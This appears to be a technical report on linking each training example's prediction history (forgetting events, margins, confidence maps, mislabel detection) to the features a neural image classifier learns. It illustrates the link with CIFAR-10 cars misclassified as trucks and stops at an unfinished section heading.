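# Linking Per-Example Training Histories to the Features a Neural Network Learns

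## The proposal to join two views of training, and the terms it needs

A neural network learns to sort images by going through a large set of labelled pictures many times. Its answer for any one picture can change during training, sometimes more than once. Researchers can record these answers to get a training history for each picture. They can also look inside the network for its features, which are the properties of an image (a curve, a wheel, a floppy ear) that its internal units respond to. They have mostly done one or the other. Linking the two means explaining why the answer for a particular picture changed at a particular point in training, in terms of the features the network had started or stopped responding to.

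*InstanceFlow* (Pühringer, Hinterreiter and Streit, 2020) describes a case where such a link would help. The paper presents a tool, also called InstanceFlow, that displays how the network's classification of each image changes during training. In this case, a developer is training a simple network on CIFAR-10, a widely used collection of 60,000 colour photographs, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes. The network confuses two of the classes, Auto and Truck, so the developer hides the other eight. The developer then sorts the images to put first those that the network got wrong in the largest share of epochs (full passes over the training data) while moving them between few classes. The top images show old, bulky cars. The network classified all of them correctly in the early epochs, then suddenly began to classify them as Truck, one after another. The developer also looks up some modern-looking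 cars at random. Many of them have roughly the reverse history, in which the network got them wrong at first and then steadily classified them as Auto.

The developer guesses that the network, over time, learned features that favour modern cars over bulky antique ones. This guess is reasonable, and the labels are not in dispute. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* counts sedans and SUVs as automobiles and only big trucks as trucks, and it puts pickups in neither class. An old sedan is therefore an automobile, and the network's later answer is wrong.

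But the class predictions aren't enough to test the guess. Suppose the record for one old car reads Auto, Auto, Auto, Truck, Truck. At least four explanations could fit this record. The network may have learned a feature for low, smooth bodywork, which helps it recognise modern cars but not this one. It may have got better at recognising trucks, through a feature for tall upright fronts that the old car happens to share. The features may have stayed the same, and only their influence on the final answer changed. Or the early answer may have been right by luck, based on something like the colour of the road, and the network never had much of a feature for antique cars.

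The comparison also has a selection problem, because the old cars came from the top of a list sorted by how often the network got them wrong, while the modern cars were drawn at random. Images chosen for being wrong most of the time will have a higher error rate than images chosen at random, whatever they show. A fair test would compare every old car in the class, including the ones that stayed in Auto, with every modern one. Pühringer and colleagues present the case as a usage scenario for their tool, not as an experiment, and do not report this comparison.

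### Three levels of detail, and a two-sentence proposal

The idea of adding a view of features came slightly earlier, from an overlapping team. Hinterreiter, Ruch and colleagues (2019), in *ConfusionFlow*, divide the ways of judging a classifier (any model whose output is a class) into three levels of detail:

1. At the global level, one number sums up the whole dataset. Accuracy, the share of correct predictions, is the usual one.
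2. At the class level, the numbers describe classes or pairs of classes. The standard tool is the confusion matrix, a table with a row for each true class and a column for each predicted class, so that one cell holds the count of autos that the model took for trucks.
3. At the instance level, the analyst looks at single examples, each with its true label and its predicted one.

The levels aggregate the same predictions to different degrees, and an analyst can follow any of them through training. The demonstration in ConfusionFlow involves the same two classes, autos and trucks. It compares a CIFAR-10 network's results on the original test images with its results on CIFAR-10.1, a newer test set for the same ten classes. Overall accuracy was lower on the new set, but accuracy alone did not indicate why. The confusion matrix showed that the network mixed up autos and trucks about twice as often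 on the new images throughout training, while most other pairs of classes looked much the same. ConfusionFlow works at the class level, so it cannot show which autos the network confused with trucks.

Hinterreiter and colleagues announce InstanceFlow as the tool for single examples in their section on future work. They then suggest, in two sentences, that for neural networks one could link instance-level confusion to "a feature-based detail view". They name three works that this view could build on. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, by Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues (2018), combines pictures of what neurons respond to with estimates of how much each contributed to an output. *ActiVis*, by Kahng, Andrews and colleagues (2017), is a Facebook tool for comparing neuron activity across chosen examples and groups of them. *DeepEyes*, by Pezzotti, Höllt and colleagues (2018), monitors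 a network's layers during training to help people design it.

InstanceFlow had no feature view when it came out. It has a flow diagram and a sortable table, and the paper ends with plans to handle more classes and compare models. Part of the reason may be that a feature view would make these tools less general. ConfusionFlow needs only each example's true label and its predicted class after each round of training, so it works with any kind of classifier, whereas features exist only inside a particular kind of model. There was also less to borrow than the three citations suggest, since most tools for inspecting activations, as Pühringer and colleagues note, show only a single moment of training.

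### What a network computes, and what training changes

A neural network consists of layers of neurons. Each neuron takes numbers from the previous layer, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and, in the most common design, replaces a negative total with zero. The resulting number is the neuron's activation for that input. For a CIFAR-10 image, the first layer receives 3,072 numbers (32 by 32 pixels, with three colour values each). The layers between the input and output are called hidden layers.

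Image classifiers are usually convolutional, meaning they apply the same detectors at every position in the image. The activations of a hidden layer then form a block with two dimensions for position and one for the detector, or channel. If the network has a channel that detects wheels, its activations are high wherever a wheel appears.

The last layer produces one score for each class, the logit. A standard formula turns the ten logits into probabilities that add up to one, but the predicted class is just the class with the highest logit. How close the decision was is the margin, the logit of the correct class minus the highest logit among the others. For an image $x$ of a car,

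$$m(x) = z_{\text{Auto}}(x) - \max_{k \neq \text{Auto}} z_k(x).$$

A positive margin means a correct prediction. For example, an old car might score 2.0 for Auto and 1.4 for Truck, its nearest rival, early in training, which gives a margin of 0.6. If the scores later become 3.1 and 3.5, the margin is −0.4 and the network now predicts Truck, even though the score for Auto has risen. A record of predicted classes alone would not show that rise or how quickly the margin changed. The margin may have been shrinking for ten epochs before it crossed zero, so a slow change could explain the antique cars' apparently sudden switch to Truck.

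Training sets the weights. A loss function measures how far the predictions are from the labels, and gradient descent adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce that loss. If $\theta_t$ stands for all the weights after step $t$, and $L$ for the loss, the basic step is

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta \, \nabla L(\theta_t).$$

The gradient $\nabla L$ gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so the step goes in the opposite direction. The learning rate $\eta$ sets the step size. The backpropagation algorithm computes the gradient by working backwards from the output through the layers.

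Each training step normally uses a small batch of examples. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so with batches of 100 an epoch takes 500 steps. A training image of an old car is in the batch for only one of those steps. The other 499 use other images, including nearly all of the 5,000 training images of trucks, and they change the same weights that the old car's classification depends on. The class the network predicts for an example can therefore change because of what the network learned from quite different images.

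A checkpoint is a copy of the network's weights saved at one moment of training. An example's class trajectory is the sequence of classes the network predicts for it at successive checkpoints. A log of predictions is enough to draw a class trajectory, but studying features afterwards requires the weights, because the activations that produced a prediction such as "Truck" can't be recovered from the log.

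### Features, and why a neuron is not always one

The word "feature" has two meanings. Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* defines a feature as an input variable, such as the temperature in a table of weather data. In research on the insides of networks, and in the rest of this report, a feature is a property of the input that some part of the network responds to. In an image classifier, early layers respond to points and edges, middle layers to contours and textures, and late layers to objects and scenes, according to the summary of earlier research in *Granular Concept Circuits* (Kwon et al., 2025).

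The simplest candidate for a feature is a single neuron. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a car-detecting neuron in a middle-to-late layer of InceptionV1, an image classifier. The neuron becomes active when there are windows at the top of its patch of the image and wheels at the bottom.

Other neurons, called polysemantic, respond to several different things. One in the same network responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. When Olah and colleagues examined images optimised to activate this neuron, they found whiskers and eyes, furry legs, and shiny car fronts as separate things, rather than a subtle quality common to all three.

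Their explanation is that the network has more features to store than neurons. In the layer after the clean car detector, the network spreads its car feature over several neurons that mostly detect dogs. This does little harm as long as cars and dogs seldom appear in the same place, because later layers can still distinguish the two from the overall pattern of activity. Olah and colleagues call this superposition. It is possible because a space with $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ directions at exact right angles to each other, but for vastly more that are nearly at right angles.

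So a feature is often a direction, a weighted combination of the neurons in a layer. In a layer with two neurons, for example, a "car" direction might give weight 0.6 to the first and 0.8 to the second. An image that produces activations of 2 and 1 then has $0.6 \times 2 + 0.8 \times 1 = 2.0$ units of "car". A single neuron is the special case in which that neuron has all the weight.

Researchers disagree about how far networks consist of such features. Olah and colleagues call their claims speculative and describe a sceptical literature which argues that networks respond mainly to texture and local structure. This doubt applies to the antique cars, because a direction that is active for modern cars might detect either modern cars or glossy paint, and the two would be hard to tell apart in photographs 32 pixels wide.

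### What a working link requires

To get from the developer's guess to an explanation takes four steps.

1. Record the predictions. At each checkpoint, run the chosen images through the network and store the result, preferably all the logits, since the margin shows a slide towards another class well before the class itself changes.

2. Describe the features. At a given checkpoint, find out what the neurons or directions respond to, and how active each one is for the old car in particular. Polysemantic neurons make this harder than reading off a list: a neuron that becomes more active for the car may be doing so for any of several reasons.

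3. Match the features over time. A neuron keeps its place in the network throughout training, but what it responds to can change, and a direction has no fixed place at all. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* already lists the sight of a model evolving during training among the things that future interfaces might offer, and adds that comparing models may require aligning their parts, down to finding the most closely analogous neurons. Without that, "this feature grew between epoch 10 and epoch 20" has no clear meaning.

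4. Connect the change in features to the change in prediction. A great many things change between two checkpoints, and most of them have nothing to do with one old car. It isn't enough that a feature appeared at about the time the car became a Truck. The feature has to account for the movement in that car's margin.

Once all four are in place, the competing explanations for the antique cars lead to different predictions. If the trouble is a truck feature for tall upright fronts, removing that feature from the late network should lower the old car's Truck score and may well return the car to Auto. If the trouble is a feature for modern bodywork, removing it should make the network worse at classifying modern cars but barely change its output for the old car, which hardly activated that feature.

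## Recording each example's path through the classes

Recording how a network classifies a fixed set of examples at every checkpoint doesn't require access to the network's internals. The set can include both training and test images, but it's best to analyse them separately, because training pushes the network towards the labels of the training images without using those of the test images.

The logits are the most useful thing to store, because the predicted class, the margin, the probabilities and the loss all follow from them. If $z_k$ is the logit for class $k$ and $y$ is the labelled class, then

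$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}, \qquad \text{loss} = -\ln p_y.$$

The old car's Auto score rose from 2.0 to 3.1, while its Truck score rose from 1.4 to 3.5. Ignoring the other eight classes, its probability of Auto fell from 0.65 to 0.40 and its loss rose from 0.44 to 0.91. Storing all ten logits for each of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images takes about 2 megabytes per checkpoint, so there is little reason to store only the predicted class.

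The conditions should be the same each time an example's predicted class is recorded. Training programs commonly crop, flip and recolour images at random, and an unlucky crop could change the class predicted for a car. Daga and Ramu (2026), in *Not All Forgetting Is Equal*, turn off these random alterations when they evaluate their training set at the end of each epoch. They also point out that batch normalisation layers, which many convolutional networks contain, can change an image's predicted class between epochs even if the network has learned and lost nothing about it. These layers rescale activations using averages collected during training, and the averages lag behind the current weights. Recomputing the averages before each evaluation would show how many of the class changes come from this lag, but Daga and Ramu did not do so.

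### One reading per epoch, or one per batch

Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues (2018), in *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning*, used a method that needs less computation. They define a forgetting event as a change from a correct to an incorrect prediction between two consecutive updates of the weights. Counting every such event would mean checking every example after every update, which for CIFAR-10 with batches of 100 is 25 million predictions per epoch. They instead check an example only when it comes up in a training batch, because the network already has to compute a prediction for it then. The example's count goes up by one if the prediction was right the last time it came up and is wrong this time.

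This count is a lower bound, because it misses a car that switches to Truck and back to Auto between presentations. Readings at the end of each epoch have the same weakness, because they cover each example only once per epoch.

The two methods take readings from different weights. In the mini-batch method, the readings for one epoch come from 500 slightly different versions of the network, and nobody saves all 500. In the end-of-epoch method, they all come from the same weights, which can be saved in a checkpoint. Anyone who later wants to know which features were active when the car's predicted class changed to Truck needs that checkpoint. The end-of-epoch method is therefore better for linking histories to features, although it requires one extra pass over the chosen examples per epoch.

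In epoch-end readings, some images may look better learned than others only because of where they fell in the shuffle. The network trained on the epoch's last batch one step before the reading and on its first batch 500 steps before.

### Scores for a single path

InstanceFlow has two linked displays for these records. The Flow View is a Sankey diagram, with epochs running from left to right and a horizontal region for each predicted class. Bands connect the regions, and a band's thickness shows how many images moved from one class to another. Users can also draw the paths of selected images as lines, although Pühringer and colleagues warn that the detailed view gets cluttered above about 100 images. The Tabular View gives each image a row with its picture, its label and a coloured strip of predictions. Users can filter the rows by the pattern of predictions over time and sort them by three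 scores.

Let $P(i,j)$ be the predicted class of example $i$ in epoch $j$, and $C(i)$ its true class. There are $k$ epochs and $n$ classes, and a square bracket counts as 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. The misclassification score is the share of epochs with a wrong prediction:

$$S(i) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\,[P(i,j) \neq C(i)].$$

Variability is the number of different classes predicted at least once, as a share of all classes:

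$$V(i) = \frac{1}{n}\,\bigl|\{P(i,1),\dots,P(i,k)\}\bigr|.$$

Frequency is the share of steps from one epoch to the next at which the prediction changes:

$$F(i) = \frac{\bigl|\{\,j \in \{2,\dots,k\} : P(i,j) \neq P(i,j-1)\,\}\bigr|}{k-1}.$$

Suppose a car in a ten-class dataset has the trajectory Auto, Auto, Auto, Truck, Auto, Truck, Truck, Truck. The prediction is wrong in epochs 4, 6, 7 and 8, so the misclassification score is 4/8. Two of the ten classes appear, which makes the variability 2/10. The prediction changes after epochs 3, 4 and 5, so the frequency is 3/7. Two of those changes, after epochs 3 and 5, go from right to wrong and count as forgetting events.

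The table compares this car with two others, writing A for Auto and T for Truck.

| Trajectory (true class Auto) | Misclassification score | Variability | Frequency | Forgetting events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A A A T A T T T | 4/8 | 2/10 | 3/7 | 2 |
| T T T A T A A A | 4/8 | 2/10 | 3/7 | 1 |
| A A A A T T T T | 4/8 | 2/10 | 1/7 | 1 |

The car in the middle row has the first car's history in reverse. The network first classifies it as a Truck and ends up classifying it as an Auto, yet its three InstanceFlow scores are the same as the first car's. None of the three formulas depends on the direction of time, so the scores can't distinguish a car that the network gradually learns to classify correctly from one that it gradually starts to misclassify. The strip of predictions does show the difference, so it is worth checking before trusting a sorted list. Forgetting counts do depend on direction,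 but they omit moves between two wrong classes, such as Truck to Ship, which the frequency score includes.

### Hard, rare or mislabelled

All of these scores ignore how confident each prediction was. Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Cartography*, use the probability that the network gives to the labelled class at the end of each epoch. They call its average over the $E$ epochs confidence and its standard deviation variability (a different quantity from InstanceFlow's variability, despite the name):

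$$\hat{\mu}_i = \frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E} p_e(y_i \mid x_i), \qquad \hat{\sigma}_i = \sqrt{\frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E}\bigl(p_e(y_i \mid x_i) - \hat{\mu}_i\bigr)^2}.$$

If the first car's probabilities of Auto were 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.4, 0.6, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, its confidence would be 0.5 and its standard deviation about 0.27. A car with a probability of 0.5 in every epoch would have the same confidence and a standard deviation of zero.

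Plotting the two numbers against each other gives a map of the dataset. Swayamdipta and colleagues made such maps for a language model, RoBERTa-large, on four collections of text problems. They call examples with high confidence and little variation easy to learn, and most examples were of this kind. Examples with low confidence and little variation are hard to learn, and those with high variation are ambiguous. The map separates examples that the network always gets right from those it never gets right, which forgetting counts alone don't do. An example that the network never gets right has no forgetting events, just like one it always gets right, because a forgetting event has to start from a correct prediction. Toneva and colleagues therefore place never-learned examples at the top of the list, as if the network had forgotten them infinitely often.

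A low confidence does not reveal why an example is hard, though. It might have a wrong label. It might be rare, meaning that few others in the dataset resemble it. Or it might be complex, because it belongs to a group that takes more data or a more complicated rule to learn. Maini, Garg and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting*, propose a way to separate these:

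1. Split the training data at random into two halves.
2. Train on one half until the network classifies all of it correctly.
3. Continue training the same network on the other half only.
4. For each example from the original half, record the epoch after which the network never classifies it correctly again. This is its second-split forgetting time.

If a sedan is mislabelled as Truck, training on the new half soon returns the network's prediction to Auto, because that half contains thousands of correctly labelled cars, many of which resemble the sedan. An unusual vehicle with a correct label resembles few examples in the new half, so training on them does little to change its prediction. Maini and colleagues prove a version of this for linear models, where the model forgets mislabelled examples quickly, rare ones much later and complex ones not at all.

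Their experiments with image networks partly support this. In a mixture of CIFAR-10 photographs and MNIST's much simpler handwritten digits, the network learned many of the photographs as slowly as the mislabelled examples, but it forgot the mislabelled ones far sooner once training moved to the second half. The evidence on rare examples is weaker. When Maini and colleagues built classes from subgroups of very different sizes, the size of an example's subgroup strongly affected how soon the network learned the example but had very little effect on how soon the network forgot it. Quick forgetting therefore suggests a wrong label, but telling a rare example from a common one still requires the learning time from the first half.

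The method also requires a second round of training and depends on the learning rate. If the rate is very low, a large network can learn the new half without forgetting anything.

### Whether the records repeat

A record from one training run might reflect the images or only chance details of that run, such as the random starting weights and the order of the batches. Toneva and colleagues tested this by repeating training with different random seeds, which change both. In all five runs, the network learned and never forgot the same 91.7% of the training images in MNIST. For CIFAR-10 the share was 31.3%. Across ten runs on CIFAR-10, the number of forgetting events per image had an average correlation of 0.89 between one run and another (1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship). To measure how much forgetting happens by chance, they also applied the same gradients in shuffled order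 to a copy of the network, which forgot each image at most twice.

Their networks learned from scratch, but it is now common to take a network already trained on a large collection of photographs and fine-tune it on a smaller, more specialised collection. Daga and Ramu fine-tuned two such networks on 2,064 retinal scans and on 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. One was the convolutional ResNet-18, and the other was DeiT-Small, a transformer that divides an image into patches and relates every patch to every other. For each training image, they fitted the curve $e^{-\lambda t}$ to its record of right and wrong predictions, where $t$ is the number of epochs since the first correct prediction. A larger $\lambda$ means faster forgetting, and an image that the network never forgot gets $\lambda = 0$. They then ranked the images by $\lambda$ in each of ten runs on the same training set and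 compared the rankings.

| Rank correlation of $\lambda$ | Retinal scans | Birds |
|---|---|---|
| Between two ResNet-18 runs | 0.45 | 0.44 |
| Between two DeiT-Small runs | 0.59 | 0.37 |
| Between ResNet-18 and DeiT-Small | 0.30 | 0.19 |

The ranking is therefore moderately repeatable across runs, and less so across architectures. DeiT-Small trained for fewer epochs, so it had less time to forget, but the gap between architectures stayed about the same when all runs were cut to the same length.

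The curve described the images' histories poorly. Only 0.1% to 0.8% of the images showed steady decay, meaning that the network got them right for a while, then got them wrong and never recovered. More than half had no forgetting events, and nearly all the rest alternated between right and wrong. Among the images that the network forgot at least once, the chance of forgetting in any one epoch was 2% to 5%, while the chance of relearning was 47% to 70%. By that count, the antique cars' one-way switch to Truck would be unusual, although it came from a simple network and not a fine-tuned one. Daga and Ramu conclude that $\lambda$ mostly captures whether the network ever forgot an image, and that a plain count of forgetting events would do this better.

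The gap between Daga and Ramu's 0.37 to 0.59 and Toneva and colleagues' 0.89 doesn't show that fine-tuning makes forgetting less repeatable, because the measures and the training runs both differ. The older figure is a Pearson correlation of event counts, which a minority of very frequently forgotten images can raise. The newer one is a Spearman correlation, which uses only the order of the images, and more than half of them tie at zero. Daga and Ramu also report rank correlations for event counts, from 0.37 to 0.56, but this removes only one of the differences. Toneva and colleagues trained for 200 epochs on 50,000 images and recorded predictions in mini-batches. Daga and Ramu trained for at most 50 epochs on about 1,400 scans or 5,100 birds and recorded predictions at the end of each epoch. Shorter runs contain fewer events, so chance has a larger effect on each count.

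In an earlier version of their study, Daga and Ramu reported that forgetting was not repeatable, with correlations close to zero. This result was caused by a bug. Each run split the data differently, but the analysis matched images by their position in the list, so it compared unrelated images. Matching them by file name fixed the problem. They suggest checking the code by comparing a run with itself, which should give a correlation of exactly 1.

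Difficulty scores can correlate highly across a whole dataset and still be unreliable for a single image. In *Dataset Difficulty and the Role of Inductive Bias*, Kwok, Anand and colleagues (2024) trained the same network 40 times on CIFAR-10 and computed a range of difficulty scores, including average loss and forgetting counts. The scores varied a lot from run to run, generally more for hard images than for easy ones. When they ranked the images by their average scores over five runs, and again over another five, the median image moved by 1,500 to 5,000 places, or 3% to 10% of the dataset. Averaging over more runs would help more than trying a different score, which would make little difference because a single shared component accounted for about 85% of the variation among the averaged scores.

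How much this matters depends on the purpose. A researcher needs several runs to call an image hard, but can use a single run's record as it is to explain why the network reclassified a car between epochs 5 and 6 of that run, because the change happened there whether or not it would happen again.

### Finding wrong labels

In practice, these records are most often used to find labelling mistakes. Toneva and colleagues changed 20% of CIFAR-10's labels at random and found that the network forgot every falsely labelled image, and that the images it forgot most often were falsely labelled. In CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, the 36 images that the network forgot most often all appear in the training set under more than one label, even with the original labels. One picture, for example, is labelled both "girl" and "baby".

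Forgetting counts are still an unreliable way to detect mislabelled images. Maini and colleagues gave 10% of CIFAR-10's images false labels and measured how well various scores picked them out, using the AUC, the probability that a score ranks a random mislabelled image as more suspicious than a random correct one. Guessing would give 0.5. Forgetting counts reached only 0.58, and on CIFAR-100 they did worse than guessing, at 0.30. Maini and colleagues suspect that the network often learns mislabelled images so late that it has little time left to forget them. Their explanation is compatible with Toneva and colleagues' finding that the few images with the highest forgetting counts are mislabelled.

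Second-split forgetting time reached 0.94 on CIFAR-10. But average confidence during ordinary training did just as well, at 0.95, so finding randomly changed labels does not require a second split. The benefit of the second split was clearer when Maini and colleagues deleted the suspicious images and retrained. With false labels in the data, deleting the most quickly forgotten images improved test accuracy, while deleting the latest-learned ones, which include rare images the network needs, did little better than deleting at random.

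Random label changes may also make the task look easier than it is. Swayamdipta and colleagues changed 1% of the labels in WinoGrande, a set of sentences in which the model chooses the right word for a gap. They changed only easy examples, where a false label stands out most. A simple classifier that used only confidence separated the changed examples from the unchanged ones perfectly. They then applied the classifier to the original data, and people relabelled a sample without seeing the existing labels. In that sample, 67% of the flagged examples were mislabelled or ambiguous, compared with 13% of the others. For SNLI, a set of sentence pairs, the figures were 76% and 4%. The classifier is good enough for choosing which examples to recheck, but not for correcting labels automatically.

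Several methods use an example's whole training history. *Hard Samples, Bad Labels* (2025) describes Area Under Margin, which is the logit for the given label minus the highest other logit, averaged over training. A strongly negative value means that the network kept giving another class a higher logit. *An automated method of identifying incorrectly labelled images* (2026) records each medical image's loss in every epoch and summarises the sequence with six numbers, including the overall average and the averages before and after the main drop.

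The final loss alone is often useless for measuring the difficulty of images in the training set. *When Do Curricula Work?* (2020) reports that after 180 epochs a ResNet-18's training loss no longer correlated with other measures of difficulty, perhaps because the network had memorised all the images, including those with false labels.

Alwis, Chandra and colleagues (2026), in *Loss Knows Best*, avoid memorisation by checking labels on videos the network never trained on. They save a checkpoint after each of 200 epochs, then average each frame's loss across all the checkpoints. One of their tests uses Cholec80, a collection of gallbladder surgery videos in which each frame is labelled with the phase of the operation. When they gave stretches of video the wrong phase label, the average loss found the affected frames with an AUC of 0.92, compared with 0.82 for the loss at the last checkpoint.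 When they swapped the order of two phases, the AUCs were 0.79 and 0.45.

These results also depended on what the network could represent. A version that looked at one frame at a time did better on wrong phases, at 0.98, but was no better than guessing on swapped ones, at 0.48. Alwis and colleagues inserted the Cholec80 errors themselves, and real annotation mistakes may be subtler. They caution that a high average loss does not prove that a label is wrong, since rare or unclear frames can also have a high loss.

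The same ambiguity affects entropy, which measures how evenly the network spreads its probability over the classes. *On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images* (2026) tracked entropy for medical images. Entropy fell steadily for most correctly labelled images and stayed high for mislabelled ones, but it could also stay high for correctly labelled images that were hard to learn, such as some images of moles.

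### From a path to its cause

A record of the logits can narrow down why an example's predicted class changed. It shows which two checkpoints the change fell between and which class was the rival, and the margin shows whether the change was sudden or gradual. If dozens of cars move to Truck over the same few epochs, a common cause is more likely than dozens of separate accidents. Repeating the training with new seeds tests whether chance played a part. If a car moves to Truck in nine runs out of ten, something in the picture probably causes it, but a move in only one run may be due to that run's starting weights or batch order.

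But different changes inside the network can produce the same record. Suppose the Truck logit equals a single feature's activation times a weight. Early on, the activation for the old car is 2 and the weight is 0.7, which gives the logit of 1.4. The later logit of 3.5 could mean that the activation rose to 5 while the weight stayed the same, so the network now responds more strongly to something in the picture. Or the weight could have risen to 1.75 while the activation stayed at 2, so the network responds to the car as before but that response adds more to the Truck logit. The logits, the margin, the loss and every score calculated from them are the same either way.

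Looking at the images can suggest which feature a network uses. Maini and colleagues trained a network to tell horses from aeroplanes, and among the images it forgot first while training on the second split were planes with green backgrounds and horses with blue ones. This suggests that the network had been relying on the background. The evidence is stronger than for the antique cars, because the forgotten images in each class had the background typical of the other class. Old cars differ from modern ones in shape, paint and probably photo quality, and the network could be responding to any of these. Deciding between them requires the activations from the checkpoints just before and just after the change.

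## Seeing which features respond to an example

To find the activations behind one prediction, a researcher loads the checkpoint, runs the image through the network and saves the output of a hidden layer. Suppose one layer of the developer's CIFAR-10 network has 32 channels and covers the picture of the old car with a grid of 8 by 8 positions, so its output has 2,048 activations. Let $a_{p,c}(x)$ be the activation of channel $c$ at position $p$ for image $x$. The 32 values at one position describe what the layer detected in that part of the picture, and the 64 values of one channel form a map of where the layer detected one thing.

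For many purposes a single number per channel is handier. The usual choice is the average over all $P$ positions:

$$A_c(x) = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{p} a_{p,c}(x).$$

The average loses the location and can make a small but clear detection look weak. For example, a wheel that produces an activation of 6.4 at one position and zero elsewhere gives an average of only 0.1.

The map and the average don't show what the channel detects. Knowing that channel 17 is active at the front of the old car is useful only after someone has found what else activates channel 17.

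### Describing a channel with pictures

The simplest way to find out what channel $c$ responds to is to run a large set of real images through the network and look at those with the highest $A_c$. Images with middling values are also useful, because they show what the channel responds to weakly. But a photograph contains many things at once, so if the images all show modern cars, we can't tell whether the channel responds to their shape or their paint.

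Feature visualisation creates an image from scratch instead. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, argue that this separates what causes a response from what merely tends to appear alongside the cause. The method looks for the input that activates the channel most:

$$x^* = \arg\max_{x} A_c(x), \qquad x \leftarrow x + \eta\,\frac{\partial A_c(x)}{\partial x}.$$

The second formula works like ordinary training, except that the weights stay fixed, the pixels change, and each step climbs the gradient instead of descending it. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) notes that this finds only a local maximum, an image that no small change would improve. The target can also be one neuron, a direction or a class. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert got better pictures of a class by maximising its logit than its probability, possibly because the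 easiest way to raise the probability is often to make the other classes less likely.

If nothing restricts the image, the result is mostly noise: fine, meaningless patterns to which the channel responds strongly but which never occur in photographs. They seem closely related to adversarial examples, which are images that somebody has altered slightly to fool a network. The remedy is regularisation, meaning any extra rule that steers the search towards more natural images. There are three main kinds:

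- Penalising fine detail, for example by blurring the image at every step. This suppresses noise, but real edges as well.
- Moving, rotating or resizing the image slightly before each step, so that only patterns that survive these changes can build up.
- Searching only among images that a second model, trained on real photographs, can generate. The results look the most realistic, but it may be unclear which parts come from the network under study and which from the second model.

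*Feature Visualization* mostly uses the second kind together with a change in how the image is stored. Any image is a sum of waves, from broad gradients to fine ripples, and the search adjusts the strengths of these waves instead of the pixels. It rescales them so that fine ripples don't dominate, and it treats colours in a similar way. The full recipe is:

1. Start from random noise.
2. Pad the image by 16 pixels, shift it by up to 16, resize it by up to 5%, rotate it by up to 5 degrees, shift it again by up to 8 and crop the padding.
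3. Compute the gradient of the channel's activation and take a step uphill.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there have been 2,560 steps.

A single optimised image can still mislead. For one channel in GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1), the basic method produced an image with two eyes and downward curves, which suggested the top of a dog's head. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert then optimised several images at once and added a term that rewards differences between them. Some of the new images had no eyes, and one had upward curves, but they all had the texture of fur. Real images broadly confirmed that the channel responds to this texture. One image that activated it showed a spoon with a colour and texture like dog fur.

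### One photograph taken apart

*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* combines these pictures with the activations from a particular image. In one example, GoogLeNet has to place a photograph of a puppy and a kitten in one of 1,000 classes.

The first step is to replace each channel's number with its feature visualisation and sort the channels by activation. The article calls the result a semantic dictionary. At one position in the photograph, the entries might be pictures of a floppy ear, a dog's snout and fur. The article uses pictures instead of words because words lose detail. For example, GoogLeNet has several floppy-ear detectors, which appear to differ in the ears' length and droopiness and in what surrounds them.

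The block of activations can then be sliced in several ways. A slice by position contains every channel's activation at one place in the photograph, and an image optimised for that combination shows what the layer detected there. Repeating this at every position gives a grid of small pictures that roughly reconstructs the photograph, with edges in early layers and ears, snouts and legs in later ones. Each picture, however, mixes together everything detected at its position. A slice by channel gives a heat map for one detector over the whole photograph, but reducing that map to a total loses the locations. Looking at every neuron separately would avoid both problems, but a layer has tens of thousands of them.

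Matrix factorisation offers a compromise. It arranges the activations in a table $M$ with a row for each position and a column for each channel, and approximates the table with a small number of groups, $K$:

$$M_{p,c} \approx \sum_{g=1}^{K} S_{p,g}\,F_{g,c}, \qquad S_{p,g} \ge 0,\; F_{g,c} \ge 0.$$

Here $F$ gives the mix of channels in each group and $S$ gives where each group is active. An algorithm chooses $F$ and $S$ to make the squared error small. In the old car's 8 by 8 grid, one group might combine three channels that are all active around the wheels. The groups fit only one image, and the article warns against reusing them for another, so a "wheel group" computed for the old car can't be compared directly with one for a modern car.

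Attribution is the last building block. It estimates how much each part of the block contributed to a class's logit $z_k$. The article uses a simple method, which multiplies an activation by the rate at which the logit rises with it:

$$\text{attribution}_{p,c}^{\,k} = a_{p,c}\,\frac{\partial z_k}{\partial a_{p,c}}.$$

Adding these values over all channels gives a position's attribution, and adding them over all positions gives a channel's. A group's attribution is the sum over its share of the activations. For the puppy and kitten, one display compares the evidence for "Labrador retriever" and "tiger cat", feature by feature. The floppy-ear detector raises the Labrador score. Clicking on a channel shows the channels in earlier layers that contributed to it.

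The same display for the old car would list the features that favoured Truck over Auto. The feature in the earlier example has an activation of 2 and a weight of 0.7, so its attribution to Truck is 2 × 0.7 = 1.4.

This is a linear estimate, and it can be badly wrong when features interact. Suppose a later unit passes on the larger of two activations, 5 and 4.9. The gradient goes entirely to the first, so its attribution is 5 and the other's is 0. But removing the first would lower the output by only 0.1, because the second would take its place. GoogLeNet has many such units in its max-pooling layers. When computing attributions for positions, the article reduces the problem by sharing the gradient among the inputs in proportion to their activations.

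*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* acknowledges such doubts and describes its interfaces as speculative. It uses GoogLeNet because that network's neurons seem unusually meaningful. It considers attribution safe between neighbouring layers, where the relationship is nearly linear, and more consistent for late features than for pixels. This supports starting with the last hidden layers when explaining why the network came to classify the old car as a Truck, and testing any important attribution by removing the feature.

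### How well the pictures predict a response

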